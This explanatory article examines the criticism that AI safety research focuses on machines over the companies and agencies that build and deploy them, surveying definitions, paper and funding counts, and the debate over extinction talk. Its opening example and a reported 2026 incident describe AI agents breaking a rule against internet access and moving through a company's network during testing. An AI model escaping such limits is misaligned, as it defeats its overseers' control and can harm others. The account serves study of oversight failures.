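# The criticism that AI safety neglects how organisations make decisions

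## What the criticism claims

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing or reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Its critics, some of whom work in the field, say it focuses too much on dangerous machines and hostile outsiders, and too little on the companies, armies and public agencies that decide what to build, test, release and use. The criticism has several versions, and a person can accept some and reject others.

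In a simple example, engineers tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions, to stay off the open internet during a test. The agent finds a way out and a monitoring tool raises an alert, but a manager decides that it is nothing serious and lets the test go on. The question is whether a safety researcher should study the agent or the manager. The researcher could ask what in the agent's training taught it to break the rule and how to train the next one better, or could ask what losses a halt would have caused, whether the manager had the authority to order one, and who would have answered for the delay. Something similar happened in June 2026 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff traced an alert to agents that were moving through the company's network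 and judged that the evaluation did not need to stop.

Working on both questions is the natural answer, but it doesn't fully settle the matter, because funders have limited money and training suited to one question helps little with the other.

### Terms

The agent in the example is an external risk, a danger that lies in the AI system or in outsiders who misuse it. It is external only to the company's decisions, and may well run on the company's own computers. The manager's choice is part of organisational decision-making, which is how a company or institution decides to train, test, release, use or stop an AI system, and who has the authority to decide. This includes routine choices. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage mentions how quickly a company patches its software and whether employees may open work accounts on their own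 phones. Both affect how easily a thief could steal a model, and examining the model reveals neither.

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Deployers are organisations that use an AI system in their own work, such as a hospital, an army or a welfare agency. A frontier developer is usually the first user of its own models, and this use is called internal deployment when it happens before or without a public release. Internal deployment can fall outside the law. In the European Union, the duty to report serious incidents begins only when a developer places a model on the market, and the main model in the 2026 incident was never placed on the market, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

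Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its developers intend. Alignment researchers study the agent in the example. Even if they succeeded, the system would be only as safe as its developers' intentions.

The AI safety community usually means the researchers, funders, non-profits and company teams who work to prevent severe harm from AI, though people disagree about who belongs to it. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote several standard definitions of the field. An influential 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues defines its aim as reducing harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of AI systems. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls it a branch of machine learning that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour. Neither definition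 covers the people who decide whether to release a system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broader definition that includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and the concentration of power in private hands. They think many safety researchers would agree with that definition if asked, but would still treat such work as marginal.

Whether the criticism holds can depend on how the AI safety community is defined. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complained that large parts of the community act as if alignment were enough. A reader replied that the complaint was circular, because anyone who counts only alignment researchers as the community will find that the community does alignment research.

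### Four claims

The general complaint contains four separate claims:

1. Attention: too little safety work goes to organisations.
2. Displacement: talk of catastrophe draws notice away from what companies do.
3. Cause: the worst harms start in the choices of organisations.
4. Priority: control over those choices is the best remedy.

Critics often make several of these claims together. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) make three in about a page in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They wrote that fear of imagined "powerful digital minds" distracts people from present harms (displacement), that those harms result from the acts of people and corporations (cause), and that regulators should hold builders accountable for their products (priority). None of these claims implies the others, although they can seem to when presented together.

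Some of these claims could be true while others were false. If funders gave half their money to the study of companies, but newspapers still printed nothing about AI except stories of runaway machines, the displacement claim would be true and the attention claim false. The reverse would hold if the field had ignored companies because it recruits people who enjoy technical problems, and no politician had lost interest in company conduct as a result. The cause claim could also be true while the attention claim was false, if enough capable people were already working on organisations.

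The cause of a risk also does not always determine which remedy should take priority. A thief who breaks in and copies a model is clearly an external risk, yet the best defence may be a company rule about phones and software patches. Conversely, an organisation's choice can lead to a death that better engineering might have prevented. One example is a 2018 car crash discussed in an essay that gave this debate much of its vocabulary.

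### Accident, misuse and structure

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to the habit of sorting all AI risk into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when people use AI unethically, for instance to make fake videos for political ends. An accident is when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the machine that failed. They proposed a third, structural perspective. Structural risk arises from the incentives and setting around a technology, and it can be high even when every machine works and nobody means any harm.

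Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrated structural risk with the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the trains ran as designed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also gave a way to tell structural risk from misuse and accidents. A change in one person's motives or competence would have made a harm from misuse or accident much less likely, but it leaves a structural risk about the same, because the next person in the same position faces the same pressures.

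In the crash, a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a person. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

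This is good evidence for the cause claim, at least in one case, but weaker evidence about priority. The engineers had reason to switch the brake off because it might stop the car too often, and a more accurate system would have removed that reason. Zwetsloot and Dafoe grant that more and better engineers might have helped, and deny only that technical work would have been enough.

Organisations also fit the structural perspective less neatly than critics sometimes assume, because a company is only one actor among competitors. If market pressure drives companies to take risks, one company can completely reform its internal rules and leave the total risk about the same, because a rival will take the risk instead. Anyone who takes structural risk seriously therefore has some reason to doubt remedies that apply only within a company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe look mainly to legislatures, agencies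 and courts, which can bind all competitors at once. "Control over organisational choices" can mean a manager's power to halt a test or a statute that covers a whole industry, so critics who argue that it should take priority should specify which they mean.

The manager who waved the alert through was negligent but did not intend harm, so "misuse" is wrong, and "accident" sounds too innocent. Safety researchers have argued over this problem. In an online discussion, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant took the original post to mean that much of the risk of human extinction, perhaps most of it, could come from negligent but unintended events that fall between the two labels. Rohin Shah, another participant, thought "accident" could cover negligence, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. If Shah is right, the old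 categories can include a company's fault, and the remaining question is whether researchers who study accidents look for it.

### The argument since 2023

Zwetsloot and Dafoe worked on AI governance at Oxford and wrote for policy specialists. The quarrel became public in spring 2023. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Gebru and colleagues replied with their statement three days later.

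The Statement on AI Risk appeared on 30 May. It was a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Critics thought the statement captured the whole problem, because the people who ran the companies had signed a warning about AI that mentioned no company and no decision by a company. In the same press release, however, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, names misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and the release calls for action on harms that people already suffer.

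The argument came back in 2025, when Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, called for less talk of superintelligence and more about who is accountable for AI systems. In April 2026 their colleague Kayser-Bril (2026) made the displacement claim bluntly in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, arguing that executives point to distant threats so that present ones look small. That autumn, after the Hugging Face break-in in July, the science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed.

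The critics fall into at least four groups, which emphasise different claims. Sociologists of accidents, including Barry Turner, Charles Perrow, Diane Vaughan and Sidney Dekker, traced disasters to the ordinary workings of organisations. Their best-known cases are space shuttles and reactors, but their work is the main support for the cause claim. Technology-policy scholars such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, give developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents and see only a limited role for alignment. AI ethics researchers such as Gebru and Bender start from harms that workers, artists and migrants report now, and they emphasise the displacement claim most. Dissenters within AI safety, such as Casper, share the field's worry about catastrophe but dispute its priorities.

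### What would count as evidence

The claim about priority is the hardest of the four to test, because it compares remedies, and a list of company failures doesn't. A useful test would compare organisations of different quality that handle similar systems. If the well-run ones, where staff can and do stop tests, had far fewer serious failures, the claim would be much stronger. If they had nearly as many, the fault would probably lie in the systems, and alignment would deserve the money. Narayanan and Kapoor offer some evidence from older industries. Competition made American garment factories, meatpackers and steamboats dangerous, and companies raced to cut corners until regulation forced them to bear the costs of poor safety. Whether the same would happen with AI depends partly on how much harm the first failures do, since those industries could learn from theirs.

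The claim that organisational decisions cause AI harms has content only if a different decision, one that was open to the people involved, would have prevented the harm. Otherwise it is trivially true, because organisations build every frontier model. Accident investigators can often establish such a cause for a single case, as they did with Uber, but a general tendency is harder to establish. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies show the same pressures that preceded the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island reactor accident and the 737 MAX crashes. The paper concedes that, for the AI companies, "consistency is not proof", and that it selected past cases with unusually full records, which show how such pressures work but not how often they end in disaster.

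Developers keep revising their published safety policies, and the critics propose using the public revision histories as a test. The companies are probably learning if the revisions follow new findings about risk, but standards are probably slipping if the revisions follow competitors' releases.

Displacement involves two claims, one about motive and one about effect, and people on both sides confuse them. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the charge that companies invented the danger to distract the public. Alexander argues that experts without company ties are just as worried, and that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is strong evidence about motive, but it doesn't address effect, since a sincere warning can crowd out other news as well as a cynical one can. Testing the claim about effect would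 mean comparing what legislators and journalists did about company conduct before and after the spring of 2023. Kayser-Bril makes a start by observing that an American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI, while by September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the words of the Statement. This establishes that a new subject arrived, but showing that it displaced an old one would take further evidence.

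Barkett and colleagues say that warnings about AI have dealt "almost exclusively" with the power of the systems. They give no count to support this, and later in the same paper they acknowledge that researchers have published widely on organisational risk. Any count of papers, staff or grants would depend on who is considered part of the AI safety community, and a low count would not settle whether organisations get too little attention, because some questions need few people. To show neglect, a critic has to name important questions about organisations that hardly anyone is working on.

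## Where AI safety research puts its effort

Counts of papers, people and grants give different pictures of where AI safety research puts its effort. Papers focus heavily on the behaviour of AI systems, while staff and grants seem more evenly split between technical work and governance, which is the study of the rules and institutions that steer AI. Researchers have not separately counted work on how companies and other organisations make decisions, which is the research the critics want.

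### Papers

The complaint dates back to at least 2020, when Juric, Sandic and Brcic published *AI safety*. They counted publications in the field and found a sharp rise since 2015, along with a "severe lack of research into concrete policies".

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed research, on 1 November 2023. A matching paper needed a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for some stage in a system's life, such as "design", "deploy" or "delete". The search returned 2,666 papers, and tracing citations from 11 influential works added another 117. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened titles and abstracts, read the full texts of the remaining papers and kept 383.

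The review sorted 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that makes mistakes when its input is corrupted. Others included adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool a model, and unsafe exploration, in which a system that learns by trial and error does damage while it learns. None of the eight is about the decisions of the organisation that builds or uses the system. Much of the work under "lack of monitoring" is meant to make the inside of a model easier to inspect, although the label sounds like a management failure.

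*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) reports that only a very small fraction of the papers it surveyed dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete safeguard. It is therefore wrong to criticise published safety research as mostly speculation about superintelligence. The findings better support the criticism that this research is mostly about machines, which may still be right.

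The missing category is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh built their types on an earlier list from DeepMind, and they wanted to know whether safety research is really about extinction, not whether it studies companies. They excluded papers whose lessons applied only to one narrow area of use, which would probably rule out a case study of how one hospital misused a diagnostic tool. Their search would also have missed a paper on accountability at AI companies unless its title, abstract or keywords contained one of the three word stems. Even so, when they mapped which words occur together in the abstracts, the largest cluster was about people and society, and it included trust, accountability and safety assurance. The search is also three years old, and it left out forum posts and most preprints, where much of the AI safety community publishes first.

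*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers later work and looks at companies in particular. It starts from 9,439 papers on generative AI, mainly models that produce text, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. A keyword search for safety terms roughly halved the collection. An OpenAI language model then discarded about two-thirds of what remained, leaving 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, and a model assigned each of these to exactly one of eight categories from its title and abstract.

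The companies' papers are increasingly concentrated in two of the eight categories, alignment and testing. Policy and governance, which includes how institutions govern themselves and how open companies are, has been a low priority for the companies throughout, as have the risks of products already on the market. Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection, not only the safety papers, for words connected with high-stakes uses and known product risks. About 67 of 1,527 corporate papers (4%) and 217 of 3,578 academic papers (6%) matched. In the totals, each institution gets credit only for its share of a paper's authors.

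| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

Of the about 5,100 papers in the table, 22 are on disclosure, audits and standards. This category comes closest to what the critics are asking for, because these are ways of checking on a company.

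The 4% is a share of all papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety, so it isn't comparable with the share of safety papers that deal with alignment. The keyword lists are also short. A paper counts as medical if it mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance, but not if it mentions only doctors and patients. The categories of testing a model before release and studying it in use overlap. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models check the testing papers, somewhere between 15% and 35% dealt substantively with products in use. The sample includes work from think tanks and government institutes only when one of their staff wrote with someone at the eleven institutions. It also leaves out system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model.

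Research on deployment can examine a product without examining how the company that released it makes decisions. For example, measuring how often a chatbot flatters its users does not show why the company released the chatbot in that state. The figures for neglected deployment topics are therefore stronger evidence that researchers neglect what happens after release than that they neglect organisational decisions.

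### Which research counts as AI safety

Any count of AI safety research depends on how the field is defined, which is disputed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broad definition based on harm, which they call the Safety Conception. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, on which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. Their evidence that the field often acts on the narrower definition includes a 2021 research agenda from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI that emphasised "long-term and long-tail risks". It also includes the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion that was created, by its own account, chiefly because of the risk that powerful misaligned AI poses to civilisation.

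A study of how a welfare agency came to cut off people's benefits because of a faulty risk score is AI safety research under the Safety Conception but not under the Catastrophic Conception. A study of why a frontier developer kept a dangerous test running could count under both, because that kind of decision might one day end in catastrophe. The Catastrophic Conception therefore allows some research on organisations, and mainly excludes research on deployers and on the everyday harms of companies' products.

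The definition also changes the size of the field. Most of the 383 papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept, covering topics such as outliers and mislabelled data, would be excluded under the Catastrophic Conception, and theoretical work on superintelligent agents would make up a much larger share of what was left. A critic thinking of that smaller set and a defender thinking of all 383 papers can therefore both be right about "AI safety".

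Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broad definition partly on practical grounds, since a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts. They also reject a third view, that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because it would exclude proposals such as licensing models according to the computing power used to train them.

Even the broad definition leaves out some of what critics care about. Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that questions about power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm reduction, and that accountability is mainly a matter of justice for people whom AI systems have harmed. Asking whether a few executives should have the authority to release powerful models at all, however safe the models are, is arguably not AI safety research on any of these definitions. Critics who hold that this question lies outside the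 field can hardly blame safety researchers for neglecting it.

### People and money

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is the best-known count of people working in AI safety. It covers every organisation its author could find that focused on the safety of very advanced AI or contributed significantly to it, and estimates each one's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. The totals for 2022 were about 300 people in technical research and 100 in non-technical work (policy, governance and advocacy), compared with about 600 and 500 in 2025. By these estimates, the non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half in three years, though some of the growth in numbers comes from the later list being more complete.

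These numbers are rough, and the author calls the final figure for each organisation an intuitive guess. One reader spotted an organisation that was listed twice, and another thought dozens were missing. Company staff are especially hard to count because many people at AI companies work on safety only some of the time. According to the news digest Mentat, the columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four AI companies. About 200 of those safety staff were at OpenAI. Her total would be more than half of the 600 technical people in the whole field, so the two counts probably use different definitions of "safety".

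Funding is harder to break down by type of work, because the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy), doesn't publish a breakdown. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives one combined figure for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field), and none for governance. The foundation committed $168 million to the three combined areas in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The individual grants it mentions lean technical, with $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab. The grant to Resolution is the foundation's largest for AI safety so far.

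Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) covers more funders. As of 1 November, their expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, though this counts some money twice where one funder gives through another. The bulletin doesn't separate technical from governance money either, but its profiles show that some large funders favour governance. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit that plans to give up to $100 million across its causes this year, names governance as its only AI programme. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to give about the same amount, supports governance work in Europe and international cooperation in Asia, and is considering funding oversight of AI companies.

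*A genealogy of AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on a table of 323 events between 2005 and mid-2026, each with a primary source. It puts 2023 grants at $18.4 million for governance and $24.6 million for technical safety. Governance had received only $0.4 million in 2018. The largest category over the whole period is fieldbuilding, at $326 million, but much of that money can't be assigned to either governance or technical safety because it pays for things like fellowships, regranting funds and a large British government programme. The author also warns that the number of events in a given year depends on how thoroughly they searched it.

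The same dataset helps to explain why the field looks more technical when measured by papers than by grants. Papers on interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, although the author could trace only about $1 million in grants for it. Governance was the reverse, with high funding relative to its number of papers. Companies and universities probably pay for much of the interpretability work from their own budgets, and governance researchers often write reports and briefings that a search for academic papers will miss.

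The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who called the complaint circular, replied to Casper by asking critics to look at what the community does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in the field, had moved from technical alignment to governance, a change that *A genealogy of AI safety* dates to 2024. Byrnes guessed that Open Philanthropy was funding governance and outreach about as much as technical alignment, and that 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, was steering roughly equal numbers of people towards each, but admitted to not knowing the exact ratios. The staff estimates for 2025 and the grants for 2023 suggest that the guess was close for the field as a whole. At least one newer funder also aims to support both. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* names technical safety and governance together as the fund's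 main focus.

Casper responded by narrowing the criticism to frontier companies and their allies, who, in Casper's view, focused on alignment more than its usefulness justified. This narrower claim is better supported, because the corporate papers that Strauss and colleagues collected are the most direct evidence about that group, and they lean towards alignment and testing. But a count of papers isn't enough to judge whether that focus is excessive, because the answer depends on how useful alignment work is.

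### Governance research that leaves companies out

Even if nearly half of the people in AI safety research do work on governance, the critics could still be right, because much governance research has little to do with how companies make decisions. For example, someone who studies how governments could track AI chips, or what the United States and China might put in a treaty, may never need to know who at OpenAI can stop a test.

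Coefficient Giving's call for governance proposals gives some idea of the proportions. It covers technical governance, policy, law, international coordination and strategic analysis, according to the listing *Request for Proposals*. The grants database Granted AI divides the programme into six subject areas, one of which is the policies of frontier companies, including their internal safety practices. If the 500 non-technical staff were spread evenly over those areas, about 80 would work on company policies. Nobody has shown that the spread is even, and the true number could easily be half or double that.

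Some governance researchers do study companies closely. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists risk management at frontier developers as one of the research organisation's main areas of work. This includes studying how an outside body could assess whether a company follows its own safety framework.

Technical organisations sometimes do this kind of work too, which makes the usual split between technical and non-technical organisations even less informative. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces that FAR.AI, a technical lab, will open a governance division. Coefficient Giving reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, another technical lab, helped conduct an independent investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A spreadsheet that sorts whole organisations would count that investigation as technical work.

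The 2026 Singapore Consensus is better evidence of neglect than any headcount. This agenda for technical safety research grew out of a meeting in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to the Consensus, most safety failures result both from flaws in a system's design and from problems in how organisations identify and handle risks. When a company discovers worrying behaviour in its system, the danger depends largely on whether the company escalates the matter quickly or plays it down in favour of other priorities. The Consensus adds that some organisations that deploy AI lack effective measures for identifying and handling risks, and that audits of organisational safety are uncommon.

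It also says that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, so it prioritises research into the internal processes that lead organisations to apply too few safeguards or none. This is good evidence of a real gap, because the people who identified it include technical researchers and employees of the companies concerned, who have no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

However, the discussion of system and organisational safety takes up less than a page in a main report of about forty pages, most of which deals with how to test, train and monitor AI systems. The contributors had ruled policy research out of scope, which partly explains this balance. Researchers also have limited access to company records. Strauss and colleagues point out that only companies hold the internal reports of their own safety incidents, and a researcher who wants to know why a company left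 out a safeguard would need those reports and probably interviews with staff. Companies' secrecy may explain some of the shortage of research on their decisions, and more grants for governance would not by themselves fix that.

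## Whether talk of extinction shields companies from scrutiny

Companies can keep their internal records from researchers, but journalists and legislators can still press them for answers. According to the displacement claim, journalists and legislators do this too rarely because more dramatic talk of human extinction distracts them. Critics suggest at least three mechanisms. Attention may be limited, so stories about runaway machines leave less room for stories about companies. Companies may benefit when people see the machine as the danger and overlook its maker, which is partly why people argued over the word "rogue" after the Hugging Face break-in. And safety researchers may go easy on an industry that provides many of their jobs and some of their funding.

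These mechanisms lead to different predictions. If talk of extinction uses up attention, people who hear a lot of it would worry less about present harms, and newspapers, legislators and funders would do less about those harms than they otherwise would. If companies gain from the warnings, they would get money, influence or lighter rules, and the industry would want more warnings. If dependence is the problem, researchers with ties to the industry would criticise it less than researchers without them.

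### Public attention

Critics who say that talk of extinction takes attention away from other subjects often name those subjects. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) mentions data centres and AI war machines. In *The AI distraction machine*, the British policy scholar Mulgan (2026) mentions facial recognition, targeted advertising and copyright abuses.

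*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether this happens to individual readers. It reports three online survey experiments run between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms or about the benefits of AI, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.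 In the third, they rated all three.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first survey they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms. Participants in the third survey thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

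One result went the other way. In the second survey, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three surveys, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051, against 0.05). The larger third survey found no drop, which is a good reason to discount the earlier result, though the effect may be worth testing again.

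The experiments are strong evidence that a few headlines don't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about whether talk of extinction distracts newspapers and parliaments. Participants could rate every danger as serious, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and committees have limited time for hearings. The control group read nothing, so the comparison shows the effect of adding a story about extinction, not the effect of running it in place of a story about a company. A person can also stay worried about biased software without asking which executive approved it.

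Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI systems as if they were people, notes that the experiments leave open how institutions set their agendas, who gets funding, who counts as an expert and what regulators look at. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

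There is some data on which AI harms journalists cover. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024 and used an OpenAI model to identify and classify the harms in each article. Of the 7,893 American articles that reported harms, 37% covered socioeconomic or environmental harms and 31% covered misuse. Another 20% covered the failures and limitations of AI systems, a category that includes both extinction and ordinary unreliability. Within this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about catastrophe and left-leaning ones about weak guardrails.

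Talk of extinction clearly did not push everything else out of the news. However, these percentages cover the whole period, so they don't show whether reporting on companies would have grown faster without the Statement on AI Risk. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls, where some of the best investigative reporting appears, and a story about lost jobs counts as coverage of a present harm even if it doesn't examine any company's conduct.

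Legislators kept working on present harms too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a sceptical philosophy paper, recounts that the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at existential risks, in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it might burden the state's AI companies, and signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites these decisions as evidence against the distraction argument, along with President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, but readers can check the laws themselves.

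*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that one US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, including one on journalism and one on election deepfakes. Leach thinks present harms got too little attention, but mostly blames optimism. Witnesses from the technology industry, who dominated the hearings, said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it and that American companies were defending American values. Senators repeated all three ideas. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but still dismissed a pause as something that would not happen. If companies were shielded from scrutiny at these hearings, the promise of curing cancer and the fear of China probably did more to shield them than the fear of extinction.

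*Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of 33 parliaments, found that lost jobs and incomes made up 53% of what members said about threats from AI. But it covered only debates about AI and work, where extinction was unlikely to come up.

The effect on funding is harder to judge. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk. That money displaced other work only if the donor would otherwise have funded work on problems such as biased welfare software, and a donor who fears extinction might have given it to pandemic preparedness instead. Swoboda and colleagues point to continued funding for AI ethics organisations, but they accept that there are some trade-offs. Removing bias from training data, for instance, may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover, so a regulator with a small staff may have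 to choose between the two.

In later tests of campaign messages, extinction didn't seem to hold the public's attention very well, which is another reason to doubt that it uses that attention up. When Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people, existential risk did worst, and messages about jobs and children did best. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. According to the forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, human extinction scored 14 out of 100 for making people willing to act, the lowest of the harms tested. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London that February.

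These results don't entirely clear the campaigners. If the same effort would have put more pressure on companies had it gone into campaigning about jobs, then talk of extinction still reduces scrutiny, because the campaigns fail. But the problem would then be a poor choice of message, which campaigners can change while still worrying about extinction.

Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also assumes that extinction deserves less attention than it gets. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, relies on the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention. Better data on headlines can't settle whether a summit on extinction is a distraction, because the answer depends partly on how likely extinction is. Someone who accepts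 the principle and puts the chance at 10% won't regard the summit as a distraction, even if it takes time from copyright, while someone who puts the chance near zero will think the time wasted.

The claim about limited attention is probably false for individual readers. Nobody has shown that it is true for institutions, and the laws and news coverage since 2023 suggest that any effect on them is modest.

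### What companies gain

Mulgan describes distraction as a deliberate strategy. On this account, AI companies have to stress how transformative their technology is in order to raise capital, but if it is even partly as transformative as they claim, leaving it in private hands makes little sense. Mulgan thinks companies get around this problem with seven tactics. They fund university ethics centres, issue vague statements about extinction, speak of AI as magic, and call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. They also place allies in government, threaten to withdraw investment, and block any new institution that could challenge them.

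Ball is more concerned with who counts as an expert. When a young researcher left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, journalists assumed, in Ball's view, that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has encouraged this deference for years by presenting its engineers as geniuses whose inventions are dangerous because they are so brilliant. In an earlier column, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes a related commercial argument, that warning about a product's terrible power also advertises it.

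Loi and colleagues add that extinction is a comfortable risk for a company to discuss because it doesn't threaten current profits, which are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if everyone dies. This argument leaves out the case that companies have most reason to fear, in which everyone survives and governments believe the warning and restrict the companies.

Mulgan puts the AI industry's federal lobbying budget in the United States at more than $40 million for the first half of 2026, with about 3,500 lobbyists working on AI in Washington, including nearly 90 each for Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. These figures show that companies work hard to influence the rules, but not that talk of extinction helps them do it. Meta is an awkward example because it is supposed to benefit from such talk, yet Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs at the time, said almost exactly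 what the critics say. Swoboda and colleagues note that he said current problems deserved full attention and complained about speculative predictions.

Ball's claim that the industry imposed the extinction story is also hard to accept as history. Ball's own list of people who gave the warning earlier includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company. More plausibly, the industry adopted a story that others had written and found it useful.

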